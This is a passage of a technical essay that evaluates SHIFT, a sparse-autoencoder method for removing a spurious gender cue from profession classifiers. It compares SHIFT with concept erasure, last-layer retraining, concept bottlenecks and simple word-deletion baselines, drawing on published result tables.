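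The fourth step is optional. The team fitted a new probe to the activations of the edited model, using the same ambiguous biographies and labels, and kept the language model frozen. The new probe will probably learn profession rather than gender, even though the labels still don't distinguish the two, because a probe tends to pick up whichever signal is easier to read, and the gender signal should be faint after the ablation. In the toy example of the previous section, training on the ambiguous set gave the intended rule once the measurement of gender was removed.

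### Results on Pythia-70M

All the scores below come from the balanced set. A gender score near 50% means the classifier's answers are almost unrelated to gender.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 67.7% | 60.1% |
| Random features ablated | 61.8% | 24.4% | 87.5% |
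| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5% | 41.5% | 73.2% |
| Feature skyline | 88.5% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

Most of the improvement came from ablation alone, which raised profession accuracy by almost 27 points and worst-group accuracy by more than 50. Retraining added another 4.6 and 13 points, respectively. The gender score fell slightly during retraining, so the classifier didn't relearn the gender rule.

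On their project page, Marks and colleagues claim that SHIFT performs as well as training directly on a balanced dataset. This is true of average accuracy (93.1% for SHIFT and 93.0% for the oracle trained on balanced data), but SHIFT's worst-group accuracy is 2.9 points lower. The table gives one figure per method without error bars, so it is hard to tell whether that difference is meaningful. Either way, SHIFT closed nearly all of the gap between the original probe and the oracle without any labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors.

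Concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a biography by how similar its vector is to the vectors of twenty words about nursing and academia, achieved a good part of the improvement without an autoencoder.

### What the comparisons isolate

The random ablation tests whether switching off any 55 features would remove the classifier's reliance on the spurious correlation. It had no effect, but it is a weak control. The lack of any change suggests that the team drew the features from the whole dictionary, where most features are inactive on any given biography. Choosing randomly among features that are strongly active on biographies would have been a harder test.

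The feature skyline tests how well the human chose which features to remove. Like SHIFT, it ablates 55 of the 67 features in the circuit, but it picks the ones that contribute most to gender accuracy on the balanced set. This requires gender labels for male nurses and female professors, which SHIFT can't have. Without retraining, both methods reach 88.5% profession accuracy, and Marks and colleagues conclude that SHIFT "optimally or near-optimally identifies the best features to remove".

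That seems too strong. Any two selections of 55 features from 67 share at least 43, so two sensible selections were bound to give similar results. The skyline is also not a true maximum, because it ranks features by their effect on gender and ignores their effect on profession.

SHIFT's 13-point lead over the feature skyline in the worst group deserves little weight either. By the arithmetic above, the skyline's accuracies of 88.5% for profession and 54.3% for gender imply an average of 84.2% for male nurses and female professors. Even if one of those groups were classified perfectly, the other could not be below about 68%, but the table lists 62.9% for the worst group. Perhaps the figures come from slightly different samples.

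The team also planned to apply SHIFT to neurons, but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them, so the table has no row for it. One example neuron seems to be active at the beginnings and ends of sentences, but more strongly on any token in a sentence that contains capital letters or numbers. Another responds positively to tokens that start with a capital letter and negatively to many others with no theme the team could identify. They could not tell whether such a neuron was related to gender or to profession, so they had no basis for keeping or removing it.

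The neuron skyline automatically picks 55 neurons by their effect on gender in the balanced set and sets each to its average value. Even with access to the balanced set, it reached only 75.5% profession accuracy. The team suggests that the neurons most involved in gender are also useful for profession, as one would expect if models spread concepts over combinations of neurons.

The neuron skyline may also have done poorly for the simpler reason that it removed too little. It classified 98.7% of male professors and female nurses correctly but only 52.3% of the other two groups, so it still relied heavily on gender. In the same paper's grammar experiments, it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of Pythia's performance, while 100 features and error terms accounted for most of it. Ablating 55 neurons may therefore be a much smaller edit than ablating 55 features. The table has no results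 for a skyline with several hundred neurons or for one with a retrained probe.

So the comparison rules out only a manual method based on neurons, because people could interpret the features but not the neurons. It is less clear how well an automatic method could do with neurons.

Yin and colleagues changed the first step, replacing the causal attribution with a sparse regression on the features of a single layer. People then removed the gender features as before. On Pythia, this reached 94.2% profession accuracy and 88.7% in the worst group after retraining, about the same as SHIFT. How the important features are found therefore doesn't seem to matter much here, provided someone reads them afterwards.

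### Results on Gemma-2-2B

The 2024 preprint reported results only for Pythia-70M, a tiny model. The final version added Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model about thirty times larger, using autoencoders that Google had already released. The Gemma circuit had 46 features, and the team judged 43 of them irrelevant.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
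| Original probe | 67.7% | 18.2% | 81.9% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.2% | 86.7% | 50.1% |
| Random features ablated | 67.3% | 18.0% | 82.3% |
| SHIFT | 76.0% | 50.0% | 51.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 95.0% | 92.9% | 52.4% |
| Neuron skyline | 65.1% | 5.6% | 84.3% |
| Feature skyline | 80.8% | 56.7% | 53.7% |
| Oracle | 95.0% | 93.1% | 50.6% |

The final result is as good as on Pythia, or slightly better, and SHIFT and the oracle perform almost equally well, including on the worst group. But retraining is essential here, because ablation alone removed the gender bias and left a poor classifier that performed much worse than concept bottleneck probing.

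Male nurses and female professors average 74.5% after ablation, and the worst group is at 50.0%, so one of these two groups must be at 50% and the other at 99%. The simplest explanation is that the edited classifier predicts one profession too often, whatever the person's gender, and so gets nearly everyone in that profession right and about half of the other. The ablation presumably shifted all the probe's scores in one direction while its threshold stayed the same. Retraining can easily correct that, even with ambiguous labels, because male professors and female nurses are enough to set the threshold.

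Probes at many of Gemma's layers did equally well on ambiguous data, so the team used the balanced set to pick layer 22, where the original probe generalised worst. They say they did this to leave the most room for improvement, and that it was the only choice they made this way. The 18.2% in the first row is therefore a deliberately bad starting point, not a typical one. Some features respond mainly to the marker at the beginning of a text. These can have large effects, but nobody could interpret them, so the team excluded them from both SHIFT and the feature skyline.

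The Gemma result also makes it harder to tell how much reading the features contributed. The team kept only three of the 46 features, so ablating the whole circuit and then retraining would have made almost the same edit without anyone reading anything. The table doesn't include this baseline for either model. If it worked too, it would be because this classifier relied almost entirely on gender. It couldn't work in general, since it would remove the same features even if the developer wanted a gender classifier.

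Yin and colleagues give some evidence that the Gemma results hold up. Their SHIFT figures for Pythia are identical to the original ones, so they are probably copied, but their Gemma-2-2B figures differ a little and look like a new run. In both Gemma sizes, the classifier was weak after ablation and strong after retraining, with worst-group accuracy rising from 43.7% to 92.4% on Gemma-2-2B and from 67.9% to 90.3% on Gemma-2-9B.

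### One cue, one pair of professions, and judges who knew the answer

Every result so far concerns gender and one pair of the 28 occupations in the corpus. The pair is convenient because nurses and professors work in different places and write about different things, so a feature for hospital words or academic words is easy to classify. Nurses and physicians would be harder to separate, since a feature for patient care would be active on both.

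Gender is also a convenient cue because English text marks it constantly, through pronouns, names and words for relatives, so an autoencoder trained on general text is likely to devote features to it. A rarer cue might not get its own feature, and would then stay in the autoencoder's error term, which SHIFT can't interpret or edit. Marks and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the large amount of compute initially needed to train autoencoders for a new model.

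The people who judged the features had also set up the confounding, so they knew that gender was the cue before they looked at any features. The experiment therefore doesn't test the paper's claim that SHIFT works "even without knowing what the signals are ahead of time". A fair test would give the 67 features to someone who had been told only that the classifier is meant to recognise professions.

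Such a person would quite possibly have succeeded, because so many of the features are about pronouns and names. But someone who read twenty of the training biographies would probably also notice that every professor is "he" and every nurse is "she". They could then delete the gendered words, a simple control that later experimenters found to work about as well. The features are easy to sort for much the same reason that the cue is easy to guess, so success here is weak evidence that SHIFT would work on cues that are hard to spot in the data.

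The sorting also depends on one team's judgement. The paper concedes that labels may vary between annotators and between tasks, and doesn't report how often two people would agree. The volunteers' interpretability ratings don't measure this agreement, because volunteers rated how clear a feature seemed, not whether it belonged in a profession classifier. Two careful judges could both find a feature for midwifery and childbirth perfectly clear and still disagree about whether to remove it.

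### Male nurses in the general text

One reader objected that SHIFT relies on general text, which presumably includes male nurses and female professors. People name a feature by looking for what is common to the passages that activate it most strongly. If those passages include women who aren't nurses, the judge can see that the feature tracks gender rather than profession. The reader suspected that the interpretations worked *mostly* because of such passages, which would put SHIFT closer to the relaxed version of Marks's problem.

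Marks and colleagues acknowledged using this text. They wrote that interpreting the features requires additional unlabelled data, but that they never used additional labels or even additional unlabelled biographies from the task. Marks's rules for the hard version allow the extra text, so the open question is whether SHIFT would work without it.

Marks strongly expected that it would. He added that larger models and subtler behaviours might make it harder to rule out alternative interpretations, but he saw no fundamental reason why disambiguating examples should be needed.

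He is probably right about the reading, partly because the judge also sees which output tokens a feature promotes, and "husband" and "née" point to gender even if every passage is about a nurse. But this was a prediction he hadn't tested. An easy test would be to show new judges the same 67 features with passages only from the ambiguous set, and compare their choices with the original ones.

His reply leaves out that the general text was also used to train the autoencoders. Training favors separate features for two concepts if they often occur apart, as femaleness and nursing do in general text. In the ambiguous biographies, every woman is a nurse, and by the later layers the activation for a word like "she" may already carry information about the rest of the biography. An autoencoder trained only on those biographies might well learn a single feature for "female nurse", and no judge could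 then remove the gender information without also removing the information about nursing. The early layers would be safer, since the words are still distinct there.

If that is right, the general text matters more for ensuring that there are separate features to name than for helping people name them. Needing this text is no obstacle for gender and profession, because anyone can get text that mentions male nurses and female professors. It would limit the method if a cue accompanied the intended signal everywhere, or was so specialised that it hardly appeared in general text, such as the marks a particular hospital's scanner leaves on its X-rays.

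## How concept erasure, balanced retraining and concept bottlenecks compare

SHIFT needs an autoencoder, a large general corpus and a person to read features. Other methods for removing a spurious cue mostly need labels instead, and some need far fewer resources. Balanced retraining changes the examples a classifier learns from, concept erasure changes the vectors it receives, and a concept bottleneck limits what it can compute from those vectors.

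### Balanced retraining

A developer who has labelled biographies of male nurses and female professors can train on data where gender no longer predicts profession. The simplest method is to randomly cut every group to the size of the smallest and retrain the full model. The smallest of the four groups in the Waterbirds training set has 56 images, so this keeps only 224 of the 4,795. Reweighting methods such as Group DRO keep all the data and give some groups more weight in the loss.

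Retraining only the last layer takes less compute than retraining the whole network. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first train a network in the ordinary way on all the confounded data. They then replace its final layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer, with a new one fitted on a small balanced set. Because this set is small compared with the number of features, the new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that makes it ignore most of them. They fit it ten times on different balanced subsets and average the weights.

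The comparison measured worst-group accuracy on four standard tasks. Three of them are recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, and spotting toxic comments. In the photographs, blond men make up 1% of the data. The spurious cues are words like "never" in the contradiction task and mentions of groups such as Muslims or women in the toxicity task.

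| Method | Waterbirds | Hair colour | Contradiction | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Full retraining on a balanced subset | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | not reported |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Last-layer retraining does about as well as Group DRO, although it needs group labels only for the validation data and Group DRO needs them for the training data too.

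The likely reason is that networks learn the intended signal even when they don't use it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced data. So the network could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

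Retraining the last layer on balanced data doesn't always recover the intended signal. In another experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the cue and a harder picture in the bottom half as the intended signal. When the cue matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy before retraining was 0%. Retraining the last layer on balanced data recovered the intended signal well when the harder picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but apparently not when it was a photograph of a car or truck. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

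The biography task is an easy case for last-layer retraining because the language model stays frozen. It never trains on the ambiguous labels, so they cannot weaken its representation of profession. The oracle that Marks and colleagues compare with SHIFT is a new linear probe fitted to the balanced set, which makes it a form of last-layer retraining. Its 93.0% accuracy on Pythia-70M is therefore roughly what a linear probe on that layer can achieve. Retraining the whole language model on the balanced set might do better.

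### Concept erasure

Erasure uses gender labels rather than the unusual people's profession labels. It changes each vector so that a linear classifier can no longer predict gender from it. A profession classifier then uses the changed vectors.

*Iterative nullspace projection*, or INLP, does this by trial and error. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, train a linear classifier with weights $w$ to predict gender, then subtract from every vector the part that lies along $w$:

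$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

Removing this direction makes the gender classifier useless, because its weighted sum is now zero for everyone. But a new classifier can usually find gender in another direction, so the method trains another one, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear classifier beats guessing the more common gender. The experiment on biographies used 300 rounds for vectors from BERT, an older language model.

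For fairness, they also trained each round's gender classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession, because gender can be unpredictable across a whole corpus but still predictable among nurses alone. This can't work on the ambiguous set, where all the nurses are women and all the professors are men, so a gender classifier trained within one profession has examples of only one gender.

Hundreds of rounds of INLP may also be unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed a single direction, the difference between the average male and average female vector. This hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the other information in the vectors less.

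Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explain in *LEACE* why erasing one direction is enough. They prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at gender if and only if men and women have the same average vector, which is equivalent to every entry of the vector having zero covariance with gender. A linear classifier's average score for women depends only on their average vector. Because the usual training losses are convex, the classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if each person's vector were replaced by the average for their gender. If the two averages are equal, that replacement gives everyone the same vector, so the classifier can't beat a constant guess.

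Many transformations make the averages coincide. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, picks the one that changes the vectors least in mean squared distance, and there is a formula for it. Let $\mu$ be the average vector, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the vectors (assumed invertible here) and $\delta = \mathrm{Cov}(x, z)$ the covariance of each entry with gender. For a concept with two values, the formula reduces to

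$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\; \delta.$$

The fraction measures how far a vector lies along the gender direction, adjusted for how its entries vary together. Applying the formula is equivalent to rescaling the data to vary equally in all directions, projecting out the gender direction, and undoing the rescaling. The formula requires no repeated training.

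LEACE's guarantee is exact but, like INLP's, covers only linear classifiers. After INLP on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. This limit matters little for a linear probe that reads the erased layer directly, but it matters more if the erasure happens early in a model, because later layers aren't linear and could recover the concept. Belrose and colleagues therefore also propose *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn. Like SHIFT, it edits the whole model, but they tested it on parts of speech and say that it still needs testing on narrower concepts.

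The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole, not to each profession separately, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) emphasises. After erasure, women and men have the same average representation overall, but the averages for female and male nurses may still differ.

### Erasure results on Bias in Bios

Both teams tested erasure on the full corpus of 28 occupations and measured bias by the *true positive rate gap*. For surgeons, this is the difference between the shares of male and female surgeons that the classifier classifies correctly. The table gives the root mean square of the gaps over all occupations.

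| Method and input | Profession accuracy, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, word counts | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 |
| INLP, summed word vectors | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 |
| INLP, BERT vectors | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| LEACE, BERT vectors | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 |
| LEACE, BERT vectors, classifier refitted | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 |

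LEACE reduces accuracy less than INLP does on BERT vectors, as one would expect, since it removes one direction and INLP removes 300. But refitting the profession classifier after LEACE undoes about two thirds of the improvement in the gap, presumably because the new classifier uses the differences between men and women that remain within each profession. By contrast, SHIFT's probe didn't become reliant on gender again when Marks and colleagues retrained it, even though the labels were perfectly confounded.

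These numbers can't be compared with SHIFT's. Gender and occupation are only loosely correlated in the full corpus, so the training data for the profession classifiers included many male nurses and female professors. The test biographies also have the same mix of men and women as the corpus, rather than equal groups.

Ravfogel and colleagues varied the strength of the correlation in a different task, predicting whether a tweet is happy or sad. The cue was whether the writer used African American or Standard American English. With no correlation, INLP barely changed accuracy (76% before, 75% after). When 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English, INLP lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%. Some of this loss is desirable, because the 84% probably included correct answers that came from dialect alone. But 67% is well below the 75%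 that INLP reached without the correlation, so INLP probably removed information about sentiment too. The damage should get worse as the correlation approaches 100%. At 100%, as the earlier example showed, erasure removes everything a linear classifier could learn from the labels.

A more careful transformation doesn't help at that point. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose one that removes the covariance with gender while keeping the covariance with profession intact. If $P$ is the matrix of the transformation, it must satisfy

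$$P\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, z) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, y) = \mathrm{Cov}(x, y).$$

On the ambiguous set $z = y$, so the two conditions contradict each other, and their theorem explicitly excludes this case. They also prove that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on its weights makes identical predictions after either one. The predictions therefore depend on which direction the developer removes, and that depends on where the gender labels come from.

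### Concept bottleneck probing

A concept bottleneck makes a classifier decide on the basis of a short list of named concepts. Marks and colleagues adapted theirs from a 2023 method by Yan and colleagues for medical images. It works in four steps:

1. Someone writes down words connected with the task. The team chose twenty, ten about nursing (such as "hospital", "triage" and "medication") and ten about academia (such as "tenure", "dissertation" and "sabbatical").
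2. The language model processes each word, and the team takes the activation at the word's last token. They subtract the average of the twenty vectors from each one, because otherwise all twenty point in nearly the same direction.
3. For each biography, they compute the cosine similarity between its averaged activation $\bar{x}$ and each word's vector $c_i$, which gives twenty numbers:

$$q_i = \frac{\bar{x} \cdot c_i}{\lVert \bar{x} \rVert \, \lVert c_i \rVert}.$$

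4. They fit a logistic regression to these twenty numbers, using the ambiguous biographies and their profession labels.

None of the words is about gender, so hopefully little gender information gets through. Apart from the division by the length of $\bar{x}$, the result is an ordinary linear probe whose weights must be a combination of the word vectors. With their average subtracted, the 20 word vectors span at most 19 of the 512 dimensions of a Pythia-70M activation, so the probe has far fewer ways to pick up gender.

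Some gender information still leaks into the probe. Language models learn from text in which most nurses are probably women, so the vector for "nurse" may point partly towards female words, and training on the ambiguous set would reward the probe for using that association. The scores on Pythia-70M fit this explanation, since they imply an accuracy of 93.4% on female nurses and male professors but 73.2% on male nurses and female professors. The leak isn't inevitable, since the gender score on Gemma-2-2B was almost exactly 50%.

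The choice of words matters too, and Marks and colleagues report results for only one list. They also subtracted the average from the word vectors but not from the biographies because this performed better, but they don't say which data they used to measure performance. If they used the balanced set, the method had a small advantage that SHIFT didn't have on Pythia.

Marks describes concept bottlenecks as arguably an interpretability technique. This seems generous by his own definition, because nobody has to understand anything inside the model. A person lists words for the task, much as they might in an instruction, and the method relies on the model's geometry for everything else.

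### Erasing a gender direction learned from other text

Erasure fails on the ambiguous set because every woman there is a nurse. But plenty of other text mentions women who aren't nurses. A developer could learn the gender direction from that text, erase it from the ambiguous biographies, and then train the profession classifier as usual. If this works, the developer needs neither an autoencoder nor labelled biographies of male nurses.

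The toy example from the theory section shows how clean the other text must be. There, $x_1$ measures how much a biography sounds like nursing and $x_2$ how female its words are. Suppose the gender labels come from a second set of nurses and professors, in which a share $p$ of people are female nurses or male professors. The covariance with gender is then $(2p - 1,\ 2)$, and after erasure the only combination left is

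$$2x_1 - (2p - 1)\,x_2.$$

The classifier then trains on this combination in the ambiguous set.

| Share $p$ in the source of gender labels | Accuracy on female nurses and male professors | Accuracy on male nurses and female professors | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 60% | 78.7% | 88.4% | 83.5% |
| 80% | 64.9% | 93.7% | 79.3% |
| 95% | 53.6% | 95.8% | 74.7% |
| 100% | nothing to fit | nothing to fit | nothing to fit |

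A source with a slight correlation does almost as well as a perfectly balanced one. If the correlation is strong, the classifier overcorrects by treating female words as evidence against nursing, so it does badly on the groups it trained on. A developer should therefore avoid a random sample of text about nurses. A natural source would be equal numbers of men's and women's biographies from each of the other 26 occupations in Bias in Bios, which already has gender labels.

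The toy example assumes that gender lies in the same direction in both sets of text. LEACE's guarantee covers only the text it was fitted to, and if the two directions differ, some gender information remains. The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it, which researchers also do to steer language models. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that projecting out such a direction is a special case of LEACE, but only if the activations average zero and vary equally and independently in all directions. Real activations generally don't meet these conditions, so projecting out a direction taken from other text may remove too little gender information or too much of something else.

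Two experiments come close to testing this idea. Ravfogel and colleagues took ten directions from pairs of words such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and removed them from a set of word vectors. A linear classifier could still tell male-biased from female-biased words 80.7% of the time, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP. So directions from a few obvious word pairs miss much of the gender information. But ten pairs are a very small sample compared with the thousands of labelled words used for INLP, so this result is only weak evidence about a direction learned from a large labelled corpus.

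In *Leveraging Prototypical Representations for Mitigating Social Bias without Demographic Information*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2024) fine-tuned BERT to predict occupations from biographies without using gender labels. ChatGPT wrote ten pairs of sentences like "This biography is about a man" and "This biography is about a woman". During fine-tuning, a penalty pushed each biography's vector to be equally similar to both sentences in a pair. The gap in true positive rate between men and women fell from 14.7 to 12.3 points, and accuracy fell from 83.4% to 82.3%. The method did better than INLP and two related erasure methods when those had up to 1,000 gender labels, but worse when they had 100,000.

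The improvement is modest, and the method discourages gender information without deleting it. The experiment also used the full corpus, where the correlation is only partial. Still, the result suggests that a few sentences can specify gender well enough to reduce a classifier's reliance on it. Marks and colleagues cite this paper among the techniques that "rely on access to disambiguating labeled data". Its training data included correctly labeled male nurses, but the method doesn't need to identify them, so it might also work on the ambiguous set.

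Marks would probably answer that erasure with a borrowed gender direction violates the problem's assumption, because it needs gender labels from somewhere. He assumes that the developer knows the cue but has no labelled data that isolate it. Concept bottlenecks are the only other technique he knows of that works under this assumption.

For gender this assumption is artificial, since the pronouns in almost any biography provide the label. It is also hard to think of a cue for which SHIFT would work but labels would be unavailable. A person using SHIFT interprets each feature by reading passages where it is active. If they can recognise that a feature represents women, they can probably also sort passages into those about women and those about men, which would give erasure the labelled data it needs. SHIFT does have one advantage in principle, since unlike erasure it can start before anyone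 has named the cue, but the first experiment didn't test this.

### What each method needs

In this table, "unconfounded inputs" are biographies that include male nurses and female professors, and "unconfounded labels" are the correct professions for those people. All the methods also need a trained model to start from, and most use one pretrained on general text or images.

| Method | Task labels | Cue labels | Unconfounded inputs | Unconfounded labels | Unlabelled text | SAE | Human judgement | Cue known in advance |
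|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining or reweighting | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Last-layer retraining | yes | for a small set | a small set | a small set | no | no | no | yes |
| INLP or LEACE on biographies from the task | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Erasure with a direction from other text | yes | on the other text | no | no | no | no | in choosing the text | yes |
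| Penalty based on sentence pairs | yes | no | no | no | no | no | in checking the sentences | yes |
| Concept bottleneck probing | yes | no | no | no | no | no | in choosing task words | no |
| SHIFT | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | in reading features | no, in principle |

The concept bottleneck has the fewest requirements and can be used without knowing the spurious cue, so a developer with only the ambiguous set could reasonably try it first. SHIFT requires much more but did better on both models, by a wide margin on Pythia-70M and a smaller one on Gemma-2-2B.

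### When some disambiguating labels exist

Once a developer has a reasonable number of labelled examples of male nurses and female professors, last-layer retraining is the better choice. It is quick, has one setting to tune, and uses direct evidence of which rule is right instead of a person's interpretation of features. Kirichenko and colleagues advise anyone with group-labelled data to train the model on it, not just use it to tune settings.

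The published results give only a rough idea of how many labels are needed. The balanced Waterbirds subset has 224 images, 112 of which break the pattern, and full retraining on a subset of this kind reached 89.1% accuracy in the worst group. That network had already been trained on a large set of other photographs, and the researchers used further group-labelled images to tune it. DivDis got above 80% with 16 labels, though it also needed unlabelled images. Kirichenko and colleagues mention a 2023 follow-up by Qiu and colleagues that doesn't need a balanced set. It retrains the last layer on held-out training examples and gives more weight to those with a high loss, so it still needs some examples that break the pattern.

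With fewer labels than that, fitting a new probe becomes unreliable, because a probe on Pythia-70M has over 500 weights. But a developer can still use a handful of labels to choose between two finished classifiers. On male nurses and female professors, the original probe is right 24.5% of the time and the probe retrained after SHIFT about 91% of the time. If the developer tests each probe on ten such people and accepts it if it gets at least six right, the original probe will pass about 2% of the time and the retrained probe will fail about 0.1% of the time. Someone who can find ten labelled people who break the correlation can therefore check whether SHIFT, erasure or a bottleneck has worked.

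## Control experiments: deleting gendered words and other simple baselines

A developer who knows that gender is the problem can delete the gendered words before training. This requires a short list of words but no autoencoder, gender labels or second corpus. Marks and colleagues didn't include this baseline in their comparisons. Another researcher tried it in 2025 and also tested which of SHIFT's ablations produced its effect.

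### Deleting the words

The researcher removed pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, then trained a new linear probe only on the biographies of male professors and female nurses. As before, the probe used activations from Pythia-70M, averaged over all tokens. The table compares the results with the original ones.

| Method on Pythia-70M | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
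|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT, only the 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| SHIFT, only the 45 other features | 84% | 58.5% |
| SHIFT, all 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, all 55 features, with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Words deleted, new probe at layer 4 | 86.5% | not reported |
| Words deleted, new probe at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 91.9% |

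With the probe at layer 1, deleting words does as well as SHIFT with retraining. At layer 4, where SHIFT's probe is, deleting words does 6.6 points worse. Perhaps the later layers combine the remaining hints, such as first names and words like "mother", into a clearer gender signal. Or perhaps the model performs poorly on text with missing words.

The write-up doesn't explain the choice of layer 1. If the researcher compared layers on the balanced set, the 93.7% depends on information a developer wouldn't have. But a developer could choose an early layer without any test data, because early activations stay closer to the individual words, which the developer has just cleaned up.

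The researcher then dropped almost the whole language model and kept only its embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token before the first layer. If $e(t)$ is the embedding of token $t$ and a biography has $n$ tokens, the probe's score is

$$s = \frac{1}{n} \sum_t w \cdot e(t) + b.$$

Each token adds a fixed amount to the sum regardless of the words around it, so the probe is little more than a weighted word count. It worked less well with Pythia's embeddings, but with another model's embeddings it reached 92.7% after the gendered words were deleted. An oracle trained on balanced data at the same place in the model got 89%. Deleting words shouldn't beat training on balanced data, but the researcher notes that the result comes from one random seed, so gaps of three or four points between methods probably don't mean much.

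Vocabulary alone is therefore enough to detect both the cue and the intended signal. The task doesn't require anything a language model computes from context, and an autoencoder whose features only detected particular words could have passed the test.

### Which of SHIFT's ablations mattered

Ten of SHIFT's 55 features belong to the autoencoder for the embeddings. An embedding depends only on its token, so a feature there can respond to "she" but not to the rest of the sentence. Ablating these ten is close to deleting the words they respond to, and it produced 89% of the improvement in average accuracy that came from ablating all 55.

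*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) had already found this pattern. The probe started at 59% and reached 86% with embedding features alone, 84% with later features alone and 88% with both.

The 45 later features alone gave 83% of the improvement, so SHIFT does not work only on embeddings. This share and the embeddings' share add up to far more than 100% because the same gender information passes through the embeddings and then the later layers, and an edit can stop it in either place. Karvonen and colleagues reached 81% by editing only layers 3 and 4, and 90% with a single autoencoder of a newer type at layer 4.

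Still, a feature in a late layer may be active on "she" and very little else, so it isn't necessarily more abstract than a word. Testing whether SHIFT can remove anything subtler would require a cue that no word list captures.

The same paper suggests another simple control, changing how the probe is trained. On Gemma-2-2B, a probe trained on the ambiguous biographies scored 86% on profession and 64% on gender without any repair. With a large batch size (the number of examples per training step), its gender score fell below 55%. Marks and colleagues deliberately chose the Gemma layer with the worst generalisation, so their starting point was much lower. A developer couldn't rely on this control, because nothing in the ambiguous set shows which training settings give the better probe.

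### Why deletion failed in 2019 and worked in 2025

De-Arteaga and colleagues, who introduced the corpus, also tested scrubbing gendered words from it. They deleted first names and eleven words, and their classifiers still predicted occupations about as accurately. The gaps between men and women shrank, but some stayed large. For the word-counting classifier, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell only from 0.85 to 0.74. The remaining text still carried information about gender, and the neural network gave more attention to the word *women* once the pronouns were gone.

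Nearly the same edit was therefore insufficient in 2019 but almost sufficient in 2025. One reason is that the 2019 task had 28 occupations, some of them very similar. Faint hints of gender can help a classifier choose between physician and surgeon, but a classifier choosing between nurse and professor has plenty of better evidence.

The toy model from the theory section gives a rough idea of how much better. Let $s$ be the strength of the profession signal and $g$ the strength of the gender signal, scaled so that a classifier using only one of them is right with probability $\Phi(s)$ or $\Phi(g)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rule trained on the ambiguous set then classifies male nurses and female professors correctly with probability

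$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s^2 - g^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + g^2}}\right).$$

The oracle's 93.0% corresponds to $s \approx 1.48$. If pronouns let a classifier predict gender correctly 99% of the time, $g$ is about 2.33 and the formula gives 12%. On scrubbed text, the 2019 neural network predicted gender correctly 68.2% of the time, so $g$ is about 0.47 and the formula gives 89.6%.

That is very close to the measured worst-group accuracy of 89.2%, but the match is partly luck, because the 68.2% comes from 21 occupations and the 2025 deletion left first names in the text. Still, the calculation shows why an imperfect word list can be good enough, since the developer only has to remove enough gender information to make gender much harder to infer than profession.

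For two similar professions, $s$ would be smaller and the leftover gender information would harm the classifier more. The corpus contains a good deal of this information. *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (2024) compares two gaps for classifiers trained on all 28 occupations. The statistical gap is the difference in accuracy between men and women in an occupation. The causal gap is the effect of changing the gender in the same biographies. The causal gap was closer to zero for nearly every occupation, so much of the statistical gap seems to come from other content in the biographies.

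A developer who deletes words from the training data must also delete them from every biography the classifier later processes. Otherwise the pretrained vectors can reintroduce the spurious correlation, as happened with the 2019 network when *she* appeared for the first time in testing.

### Marks's reply

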